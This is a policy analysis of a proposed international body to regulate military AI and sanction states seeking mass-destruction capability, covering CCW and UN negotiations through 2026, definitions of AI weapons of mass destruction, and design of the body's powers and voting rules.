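# An international body to regulate AI weapons, and economic sanctions against states that seek mass-destruction capability

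## The proposal and the present state of international rules

Under the proposal, a multilateral body would set rules for developing and selling military AI, and states that broke those rules to gain weapons able to kill on a mass scale would face economic sanctions. No such body exists. The idea borrows from nuclear arms control, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects facilities and the UN Security Council can impose sanctions on a state that breaks the rules. States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014, and more recently military AI in general, but they have not agreed on a binding rule for either.

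To restrain anyone, the plan has to work as a chain of five steps:

1. A rule. States agree on what nobody may develop, buy or sell.
2. Detection. Someone gathers evidence that a state is breaking the rule.
3. A finding of non-compliance. An authority that the members recognise decides formally that the state has broken its obligations.
4. A penalty. Other states impose sanctions.
5. Relief. Those states lift the sanctions once the offender complies.

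If any step fails, the rest stop working. Without a precise rule, inspectors do not know what to look for, and the accused government can answer that it broke no promise. Without detection, there is no evidence for a finding. If nobody has the authority to make a finding, each government decides for itself whom to punish, and the accused state's trading partners have an excuse to keep trading with it. A finding without a penalty only causes the offender some embarrassment. The prospect of sanctions relief provides much of the incentive to comply, because a government that expects sanctions to stay whatever it does gains little by giving the weapon up.

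Military AI is AI that armed forces use for any purpose, including logistics, target selection and weapons. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person who activates it may therefore not know exactly what it will strike, when or where, as the Turkish outlet Anews explained in November 2026. The two categories only partly overlap, since a drone whose pilot chooses every target is not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

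Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, arms or travel that sender states use to try to change, limit or condemn a target state's conduct. Here that conduct is the pursuit of weapons of mass destruction, which the UN has defined since 1948 as nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons and any future weapon of comparable effect. Advocates of sanctions often aim them at "rogue states", a political label for governments that, in the speaker's view, defy international rules on weapons. The label has no legal standing, and writers use it loosely. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, for example, uses "rogue hegemons" to refer to the great powers. An international body could not rely on such a term and would have to show what a particular state did.

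### Military AI in current wars

Armed forces already use AI, though some uses are better documented than others. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that US forces used the Maven Smart System, a military decision-making platform, to help identify targets in Iran during the US-Israeli airstrikes of February to April 2026. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* reports that both sides in Ukraine have flown AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack. Analysts treat both uses as established.

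Other claims rest on press reports. According to Hiebert, the Wall Street Journal and Axios reported that US forces in Iran relied on Claude, Anthropic's language model, working inside Maven to assess intelligence and plan strikes. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, retelling a Guardian report in *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, said that Israel and the United States used AI targeting for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. Pearson writes in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in February 2026 "reportedly" drew on real-time location analysis. That would show fast intelligence work, but not that software chose the target.

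The use of fully autonomous weapons is the least certain point. Activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few places but not widely, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Public information often does not show how much a human was involved in a given attack. A body that had to prove a violation would face the same difficulty, since a drone can leave identical wreckage whether or not a human controlled it.

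### The Geneva talks, 2014 to September 2026

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to all of these systems. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. States have long disputed whether autonomous weapons need rules of their own, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has 128 parties and separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

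Supporters of a new protocol often cite the ban on blinding lasers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned these lasers before their use became widespread, and that states can do the same for autonomous weapons if they act early. The precedent is real, but the comparison has a weakness because several armies now regard autonomy as central to their plans.

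The parties held informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, and in 2016 set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. Several dozen states then asked to negotiate a ban, but Israel, Russia and the United States opposed this, and Russia blocked consensus, according to Arms Control Today. At the 2021 Review Conference, one of the treaty's five-yearly reviews, the parties agreed to only ten more days of expert talks for the following year. Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* attributes this to a few states, chiefly Russia and the United States, that had ambitious plans for such weapons and little wish to accept limits on them.

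The group made more progress under its first three-year mandate, which the parties gave it in 2023. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft, called the "rolling text", and revised it after each session. During one week in March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on that text rose from over 40 to over 70, by the count of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). On 4 September the group adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. The report set out elements of a possible instrument but left its legal nature open.

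The news agency RBC-Ukraine reported in *Росія не зняла заперечень* that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft in Geneva and removed a requirement for a human to check AI-selected military targets before a strike. If that account is right, the September consensus was reached by dropping the clause that bears most directly on how Maven and similar systems work.

### Votes and exchanges at the United Nations

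The General Assembly decides by majority, so a single state cannot block it, but its resolutions on these subjects are not binding. Member states vote on disarmament resolutions first in the First Committee, where they all have a seat, and then in the full Assembly. In November 2023 the committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In the full Assembly, 152 states voted for a resolution on these weapons that year and 166 did the next, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

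In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a third such resolution by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the states that voted against it: the United States, Israel, Russia, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea. Support had hardly changed since 2023, but the opposition had. In 2023 Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution, Israel abstained, and the United States neither opposed it nor abstained.

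On the same day the Assembly passed resolution 80/58, which deals with military AI as a whole, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. The third text, a demand that humans keep control over nuclear command systems that include AI, was the most closely related to weapons of mass destruction and received the least support of the three. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions, and France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those voting against.

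In October 2026 the First Committee approved a text that the Red Cross describes as a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. The Red Cross says 163 states backed it, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots gives the same figure in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Resolution 80/58 had one practical result, an "informal exchange" in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare calls it the first gathering on military AI held under UN auspices. Delegates discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill, but agreed on none. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, most states wanted a permanent UN process, and many preferred an open-ended working group, a negotiating format that any member may join.

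The United States stayed away. When its delegates voted against the resolution, they had argued that settling the future of AI at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty. In the First Committee in October 2026, they also said that the UN was not the right place to debate military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Russia attended in June. Its delegates rejected binding measures but accepted further dialogue if it ran by consensus and included all the big powers, and they suggested the UN Disarmament Commission as the host. Just Security calls the suggestion mischievous, because American objections had already kept that commission from meeting formally in 2026. China voted for the resolution, came to Geneva and supported a new process, though as a major military power it has reasons not to hurry.

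Efforts outside the UN's main bodies have made no more progress. At the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series that the Netherlands began in 2023, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the non-binding declaration of February 2026. The United States and China were among those that refused. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research has a new centre on AI and security, funded by all five major nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). But the guidelines for companies that the institute was preparing in October 2026 will be voluntary.

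### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what should follow the expert group's report. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) set out beforehand. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made a similar proposal. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty during the week.

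Russia led the resistance. Diplomats who took part told the Guardian, as reported by RBC-Ukraine, that the Russian delegation deliberately dragged out the talks and did not act in good faith, while the American delegation looked for wording that everyone could accept. But the United States also declined to commit to a binding treaty, and Africanews lists it with Russia and Israel among the arms producers that opposed regulation. According to the same Guardian account, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, while China, Iran and Ukraine were among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to.

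These positions show that a vote in the Assembly may commit a government to little. Of the six states that preferred a non-binding text, only Turkey had abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution of December 2025, and none had voted against it. That resolution referred to "future negotiations" only in general terms. Several governments that could accept this wording would not accept a mandate to write binding law within a year.

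Some delegations held that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Treaty supporters replied that these weapons raise new problems. The Red Cross cited unpredictability, since a machine that picks its own target may not follow a known path as a bullet does. On timing, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months and dismissed an American suggestion of five years.

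Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said that participants settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. English-language reports of the mandate use "elaborate". The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 on an instrument about how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend a legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. The mandate does not commit states to a treaty or to the prohibition of any particular weapon, and because the group works by consensus, any party can still refuse the result.

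Reactions to the outcome depended on what people had hoped for. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called it a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years", in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Past experience supports the sceptics. The weak 2021 mandate also required the experts to "elaborate" by consensus, and five years later there was still no treaty. The new mandate at least names an instrument as the intended product and sets a date for taking up the question of its legal form. If the CCW fails again, treaty supporters can turn to the General Assembly, which Stop Killer Robots had identified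 before the conference as another place to start negotiations.

All of this work belongs to the first of the five steps, the rule. Most of it concerns autonomous weapons in ordinary combat, not the mass-destruction capability that the proposed sanctions would punish. None of these processes has inspectors or the power to penalise a state. The November conference was also supposed to review how parties have carried out the CCW and its existing protocols, but procedural disputes prevented even that review.

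## Deciding which AI weapons the body would control

The body can find a state non-compliant only if outsiders can show that the state crossed a clear line. A promise to avoid "dangerous military AI" would be too vague to set one, so members have to agree on which weapons the body would control before they give it any powers.

Deciding which weapons to control is harder because the proposal covers both military AI and weapons of mass destruction, which overlap only in part. Software that plans an army's fuel deliveries, for example, is military AI but has nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction.

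### The definition of 1948

In 1948 the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments had to separate weapons of mass destruction from the ordinary weapons in its own remit. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979) records that the Commission's first resolution listed atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. The resolution also included any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the others on the list. The Office's *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) contains the same wording.

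The commission also heard a proposal to define the weapons purely by their effect. According to TIME's *Armaments*, the American adviser Franklin Lindsay wanted to cover any invention that could kill and destroy as widely as a natural disaster or an epidemic. The commission instead chose a list with an open-ended clause. Governments can see from the list which weapons are covered today, and the clause leaves room for inventions that nobody had foreseen.

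An AI weapon would have to qualify under that clause, which sets no threshold for deaths or damage. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre, illustrates the problem with ricin, a biological toxin that assassins have mostly used on single victims, such as the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov. The clause would cover even a handgun if a new weapon only had to match ricin, but almost nothing if it had to match the atomic bomb.

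National practice does not settle the question either. Kallenborn cites a count of 20 different definitions of "weapon of mass destruction" within the US government alone, some based on the type of weapon and others on its effects. The Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty restrict where states may place weapons of mass destruction but do not define them, so classifying an AI weapon as one would extend both treaties to it.

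AI could add to mass-destruction capability in three ways. An army could launch large numbers of autonomous weapons together. Scientists could use AI to help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A government with nuclear weapons could use AI in the system that commands them.

### Large swarms of armed drones

In 2017 the AI researcher Stuart Russell showed a short film, *Slaughterbots*, at a CCW meeting. In the film, small drones use facial recognition to find and kill people, and their fictional manufacturer claims that $25 million worth could wipe out half a city. Kallenborn quotes Russell as arguing that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "automatically because you can launch as many as you want". An army needs 10,000 soldiers to fire 10,000 rifles, but autonomous weapons need no operators, so only money, factories and the ability to coordinate the machines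 limit the size of an attack.

Kallenborn applies the argument to armed, fully autonomous drone swarms, which he defines as groups of drones that exchange information, adjust to one another, and move and pick targets by themselves. He finds them similar in scale to existing weapons of mass destruction, because an army can add drones until the swarm passes any threshold for mass casualties. He also finds them similar on moral grounds, because current software cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. The swarms kill differently, with bullets and explosives rather than disease, poison or radiation, but Kallenborn considers the two similarities enough to class them as weapons of mass destruction.

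Kallenborn's evidence on scale comes mostly from demonstrations. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he notes that Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, and argues that the larger group could inflict mass casualties if each drone carried a bomb. But Intel's drones did not face gunfire or jamming. In 2020 he could find no true swarm attack from which to judge the harm. The nearest case was a raid by 13 homemade drones on two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018. Russia said it stopped them all, while the rebels claimed to have destroyed an expensive missile launcher. In a later book chapter, *Swarming Drones*, Kallenborn identifies Israel as the first state to use a swarm in combat, in May 2021.

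Kallenborn himself raises several practical objections. Small drones depend on batteries and fly badly in wind, rain or snow. Larger ones fly further and carry more, but they cost more and are easier for conventional air defences to hit. In a later chapter he adds that a swarm needs a strong industrial base, so it is a less obvious choice for a poor or isolated state. Defenders can also use nets, guns, jamming and high-powered microwaves, and one inventory he cites lists 537 counter-drone systems on the market. He therefore expects swarms to be a poor substitute for nuclear weapons as a deterrent, even if they could kill many unprotected civilians.

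The argument about civilians is weaker than the argument about scale, because better software could undo it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Kallenborn cites, thinks that machines may one day distinguish civilians from soldiers better than humans do, partly because a machine, unlike a soldier, does not risk its life by holding fire. Kallenborn replies that this requires near-human judgement, which he did not expect soon. But even a swarm with excellent recognition could be used for mass murder, because precision lowers the death toll only if the attacker wants to spare people. The drones in *Slaughterbots* are frightening because they hit their intended targets, and Kallenborn warns that a government could program a swarm to pick out an ethnic group. Weber (2023), in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, objects that armies and manufacturers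 play down the danger by presenting such weapons as "precise and clean".

That leaves scale, which depends heavily on defences. The death toll is the number of drones launched, times the share that get through, times the average number of people each of those kills. To take invented figures, suppose an attacker launches 10,000 drones at a city, and each one that gets through kills 0.5 people on average, since some miss or strike empty ground.

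| Share that get through | Hits | Deaths | Drones needed to kill 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 4,500 | about 2,200 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 20,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 200,000 |

If each drone costs $1,000, an attack that kills 1,000 people costs about $2.2 million against a nearly undefended city and $200 million against a very well defended one. The 50% row resembles the one modelled attack that Kallenborn reports, in which eight drones sent against an American destroyer hit it about four times. He adds that jamming could considerably reduce the number of hits.

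The calculation assumes that defences stop a fixed share of the drones, as a jammer that affects a whole area might. But defenders using guns and interceptor missiles can run out of ammunition. If they can shoot down only 3,000 drones, a swarm of 3,000 kills nobody, one of 10,000 kills 3,500 people and one of 20,000 kills 8,500. Doubling the swarm from 10,000 to 20,000 therefore more than doubles the deaths. Russell's claim that numbers alone create the danger is strongest when defences have a limit like this.

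### AI that helps make chemical and biological weapons

Here AI contributes knowledge, and the resulting weapon may contain no AI. Most of the public evidence comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic and OpenAI ask whether a model could help a novice make a known weapon, and whether it could help experts make a new one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes two thresholds, CB-1 and the higher CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and deploy a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 out of caution and judges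 that it does not reach CB-2. The company reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July.

Anthropic's own tests gave mixed results. Biology experts who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved experts meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave it the top score. The reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and doses that were guesses.

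In a separate exercise, biologists worked with the model for 16 hours on a harmless goal, protecting crops from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of specialists in plant disease. This suggests a model can narrow a gap in expertise at the planning stage, although nobody had to carry out the plans.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar judgement. OpenAI treats Astra as "High", its level for models that could meaningfully help novices with known threats, but not as "Critical", its level for models that could help experts create a highly dangerous new threat. Astra scored about 56% on a test of virology troubleshooting, where human virologists averaged 22%. It scored below the experts' benchmark on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols. OpenAI calls the "High" rating a precaution and says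 laboratory trials might change it.

Both companies are assessing their own products, and a developer can reasonably restrict a model because it *might* help a novice. A state's accusers would need to show that the model did help, or at least that officials used it for that purpose. Anthropic's earlier *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, from June, gave the company's view that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources. That describes most governments better than the novice test does, but it is still a judgement about what a model could do.

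A laboratory trial offers more direct evidence about novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no protocols and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

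Almost nobody completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four people with AI did (5.2%) and five without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. AI users also got further through most of the procedures, even when they did not finish.

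The trial is good evidence that language models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about states, because a government can hire trained biologists, and a model that saves experts time may matter more to a weapons programme than one that helps beginners with basic lab work. The models in the trial are also more than a year older than those in the September system cards. The companies set no comparable threshold for nuclear weapons, and a government with a model's help would still need to obtain enriched uranium or plutonium.

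### AI in nuclear command

The danger of adding AI to nuclear command is that a government may use the weapons it already has by mistake, or faster than its leaders can think. Software could misread a warning of incoming missiles, recommend a response under time pressure or, in the extreme case, launch without a human decision.

Sanctions on states that seek mass-destruction capability do not fit this case well, because the states concerned already have it. The relevant rule would govern what the software may decide. The General Assembly's 2025 demand for human control over nuclear command is one such rule, though several nuclear powers opposed it.

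### The CCW dispute over definitions

States in the CCW have been unable to agree since 2014 on what an autonomous weapon is, and the body would face a broader question. The Red Cross favours a broad definition, which would include equipment that armies have used for years. Kallenborn mentions Patriot air-defence missiles, American sea mines and a South Korean gun turret on the border with North Korea as weapons with some autonomy. Governments that own such equipment have reason to want a narrower definition or rules that stop short of a ban.

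China proposed a very narrow definition in a paper to the expert group in 2018. It covered only lethal weapons that act without a human for the whole mission, cannot be stopped once they have started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways people did not expect. Few armies would want a weapon they cannot switch off, so a ban on this class would barely restrict them. If China still has the same class in mind, its support for a new protocol in November 2026 commits it to less than it seems to.

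Kallenborn's definition falls between the two. He says a fully autonomous weapon must move as well as choose its targets, which excludes the Korean turret. The army that installed the turret knows where it will stay, and few civilians enter the border zone, whereas the same turret on wheels could follow a target into a village.

States also disagree about how much a human must intervene. An operator who approves an area and a two-hour window has intervened in one sense, but the machine still chooses whom to hit there during that time. Diplomats can cover this disagreement with a vague phrase, and the CCW's experts now have until 2028 to agree on wording. A body that imposes penalties would need a precise definition, because an accused state would choose whichever reading of a vague one suited it.

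### Three ways to draw the line

Members could define the controlled weapons by their effect, their technical features or how states use them. These methods give different results for four systems the body would probably encounter: a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it), a swarm of 10,000 armed drones, targeting software, and a general-purpose AI model.

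| System | By effect | By technical feature | By use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition | Not controlled: one small warhead | Controlled if it picks its own target | Depends on where and at whom the army fires it |
| Swarm of 10,000 armed drones | Controlled if enough drones would get through | Controlled if the drones coordinate and pick targets themselves | Controlled if the army sends it against civilians |
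| Targeting software | Not controlled: it destroys nothing by itself | Not controlled if a human approves each strike | Controlled if staff strike without checking its output |
| General-purpose model | Unclear: depends on the user's skills and materials | Not controlled unless members set a capability threshold | Controlled if a weapons programme uses it |

Defining the controlled weapons by their effect would stay closest to the 1948 definition and to the purpose of the sanctions. But the same 10,000 drones in the illustration above could kill thousands of people in one city and a few dozen in another. A government could also buy the drones in batches of 500, none of which would look like a weapon of mass destruction. Kallenborn adds that a definition based only on effect would include the airliners that terrorists crashed on 11 September 2001.

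Technical features are easier to write into a treaty or an export list. Members could control any group of more than, say, 1,000 armed drones that coordinate with one another and choose their own targets. A manufacturer could avoid that control by building swarms of 999, or by programming 10,000 drones in advance to attack fixed points without communicating, which would kill as many people. A software update might change whether a single loitering munition is controlled, because full autonomy, as Kallenborn writes, "exists primarily in code".

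Controls based on what a model is are least suited to general-purpose models. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which anyone may use, and Mythos 5.1, which the company reserves for vetted customers, are the same model with different safeguards, so such a control would treat them alike.

Rules about use work best for targeting software. Members could require a person to check each target the software proposes before an attack. American and Russian delegates reportedly removed this requirement from the CCW text in September 2026. For weapons of mass destruction, a rule about use takes effect too late, because a state would break it only by attacking, such as by sending a swarm against a city. The proposed sanctions are meant to stop a state while it is still acquiring the capability.

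The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by treating a toxic chemical as a weapon unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that match that purpose. The body could likewise allow civilian use of general-purpose models but forbid states to use them to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Existing treaties already prohibit much of that conduct, so the new rule would mainly let the body act on the AI part of a weapons programme, for example when a ministry seeks a model without biological safeguards.

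No single method covers all four systems, so a workable scope would have to combine methods. Armed swarms need a technical definition with a numerical threshold, and general-purpose models need a rule about purpose. Targeting software and nuclear command need rules about which decisions a human must make. Members could regulate individual loitering munitions without treating them as weapons of mass destruction, and reserve the most severe sanctions for large swarms and for weapons programmes that use AI. They could then use the test of effect to decide what to add to the list later.

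Any threshold for swarm size will be partly arbitrary. Kallenborn doubts that states could fix an exact threshold even for military intervention, though he is sure that sending 10,000 drones against civilians is different from sending two against a military base. For sanctions, members would have to choose a number between those cases before they know which government will exceed it first.

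## Choosing the body's form, powers and voting rules

The body will have to set the threshold for drone swarms, revise it as the technology changes, and decide when a government has crossed it. Its designers must first choose the legal instrument that creates it, its powers, its voting rules, and its staff and budget.

Governments have chosen the form, powers and voting rules of international arrangements before. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five of these arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods. Five cases are too few to prove that any one feature makes an arrangement succeed,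 but they show what governments have been willing to accept. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering and terrorist financing, is a useful sixth case because it puts pressure on governments without a treaty.

### The founding instrument

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and it can give inspectors a legal right to enter their territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors this right in its 193 member states. The Biological Weapons Convention also bans an entire category of weapons and has 187 parties, but it has no inspectorate. Negotiators usually have to trade strength against membership. Chesterman (2021) writes in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* that "Stricter laws would have fewer adherents; more robust institutions fewer members." A state that intends to build the banned weapon can also refuse to sign.

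The UN Security Council could create the body through a resolution, which can bind every UN member whether or not it agrees. In 1991 the Council created a commission to disarm Iraq, and in 2004 its resolution 1540 obliged all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. But each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and all five are developing military AI. They might send inspectors to one country that alarms them all, but they are unlikely to create a permanent body with authority over themselves.

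Countries that make the relevant goods can instead form a suppliers' club. One such club, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and is voluntary. Its members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control, and each government decides how to apply them. No member has to admit inspectors, so a club suits rules on sales better than rules on development. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that like-minded countries reach decisions more easily among themselves but may find it harder to bring others in later.

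What the founding document commits states to matters more than what it is called. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, borrow a test from Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who call a commitment "hard" if it is precise, it is legally binding, and a third party interprets and applies it. An arrangement can be hard in one respect and soft in another. Wassenaar's lists are precise, but they are not legally binding and no third party applies them. The Biological Weapons Convention is legally binding but leaves its parties to judge one another's conduct. The Chemical Weapons Convention is hard in all three respects.

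Sanctions for breaking rules on AI weapons would need an equally hard commitment, because an accused government could use a weakness in any of the three respects to contest the finding.

### Powers

The body could set standards, inspect, make findings and impose penalties. Existing organisations hold some of these powers, but none of those described below imposes economic sanctions itself.

| Organisation | Rules | Inspections | Findings | What follows a finding |
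|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Non-binding safety standards; checks obligations under other treaties | Yes | By its Board of Governors | Report to the Security Council |
| OPCW | Applies the Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, some at short notice | By its members | Suspension of rights, recommended measures, or referral to the Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The treaty itself | No | No standing procedure | Parties consult, or complain to the Security Council |
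| Wassenaar Arrangement | Non-binding control lists | No | No | Each government decides for itself |
| FATF | Non-binding standards | Reviews of national laws and enforcement | Public lists of deficient jurisdictions | A call for states to protect themselves |

IAEA inspectors check that states are not secretly building nuclear facilities or diverting material to weapons. They report to the Board of Governors, which judges whether a state has kept its obligations. The most the agency can do about a violation is refer the case to the Security Council.

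The OPCW can go slightly further. A member that suspects another can request a challenge inspection, which can begin at 12 hours' notice. The accused government cannot refuse it. If a state does not correct a violation, the members can suspend its rights in the organisation, recommend that governments impose sanctions, or take the case to the Security Council. They suspended Syria's rights in April 2021 after it kept using chemical weapons. But Russia protected Syria in the Council, and Wasil and colleagues still called the case largely unresolved in 2024.

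The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention send each other annual reports on laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. The Soviet Union had signed the convention, but between 1973 and 1991 its secret Biopreparat programme employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox. Western governments learned the programme's size only from defectors, the first in 1989. Wasil and colleagues take this as evidence that verification is essential.

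The contrast with the IAEA is limited, because its inspectors can also miss secret sites. An Iranian opposition group, rather than the agency, exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then found that Iran had violated its obligations, and the agency reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Inspection powers let the agency investigate an accusation by Iran's enemies and turn it into a finding that other governments accepted, and an AI body would need the same ability.

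Inspections for AI weapons would also face the objections that defeated inspections for biological weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol, arguing that a cheating state could still hide work at undeclared sites. American officials also worried that inspections could expose companies' secrets. Both problems are likely to be worse with AI, since software is easier to hide than a fermenter and inspectors may be examining a company's most valuable model.

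The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies on publicity. It sets standards for national laws, checks whether governments adopt them and publishes lists of jurisdictions that fall short. Banks then treat business with a listed country as risky, so the country loses money without a UN vote. Ho and colleagues note that many states follow the standards without being full members because they consider it in their own interest.

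An AI body could publish a list like the FATF's, though probably with less effect. Banks have their own reasons to avoid dirty money, while a drone manufacturer may welcome a customer whom its competitors refuse. The FATF also judges laws and institutions, which a government can show to visitors. An AI body would probably find it harder to assess a weapons programme, because a government would hide it.

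The most realistic arrangement is for the body to set rules, inspect and make findings, while states impose the economic penalties. Governments have not given the IAEA or the OPCW the power to impose such penalties, and there is little reason to expect them to give it to a new organisation. The body could still impose milder penalties itself, such as suspending a member's vote or access to shared technology, when the Security Council does not act.

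### Voting rules

Large organisations usually leave regular decisions to a smaller board. All members of the IAEA, 178 in 2024, meet once a year, while its 35-seat Board meets five times a year. Thirteen Board seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 seats divided among the world's regions, and some of each region's seats are reserved for the states with the most advanced chemical industries.

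Wasil and colleagues suggest that leading AI states could likewise have permanent seats or extra votes. This would give the body expertise and make it harder for those states to ignore. But it would also put the governments most able to build large swarms on the board that judges them, so the voting rule has to work even when the accused state is a board member.

Suppose a 41-member board votes on a finding that a state has built a forbidden swarm, and 27 members support the finding, 6 oppose it and 8 abstain.

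Under consensus, the finding fails. A single objection would have been enough, and the accused state could have raised it itself.

Under a qualified majority, the result depends on whether abstentions count. If the threshold is two-thirds of all 41 seats, the finding needs 28 votes and fails by one. If only votes for and against count, the threshold is two-thirds of 33, or 22, and the finding passes easily. The accused state's trading partners may prefer abstaining to defending it in public, and when all seats count, their abstentions have the same effect as votes against the finding.

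Under reverse consensus, a decision stands unless every member rejects it. The finding has the support of 27 members, but it would stand with only one. This makes the rule dangerous when an accusation is weak. The last column of the table shows a second invented vote, on a weak accusation that only the accuser and one ally support.

| Rule | Votes needed | Strong case: 27 for, 6 against, 8 abstain | Weak case: 2 for, 33 against, 6 abstain |
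|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objections | Fails | Fails |
| Two-thirds of all seats | 28 for | Fails | Fails |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | 22 for in the strong case, 24 in the weak one | Passes | Fails |
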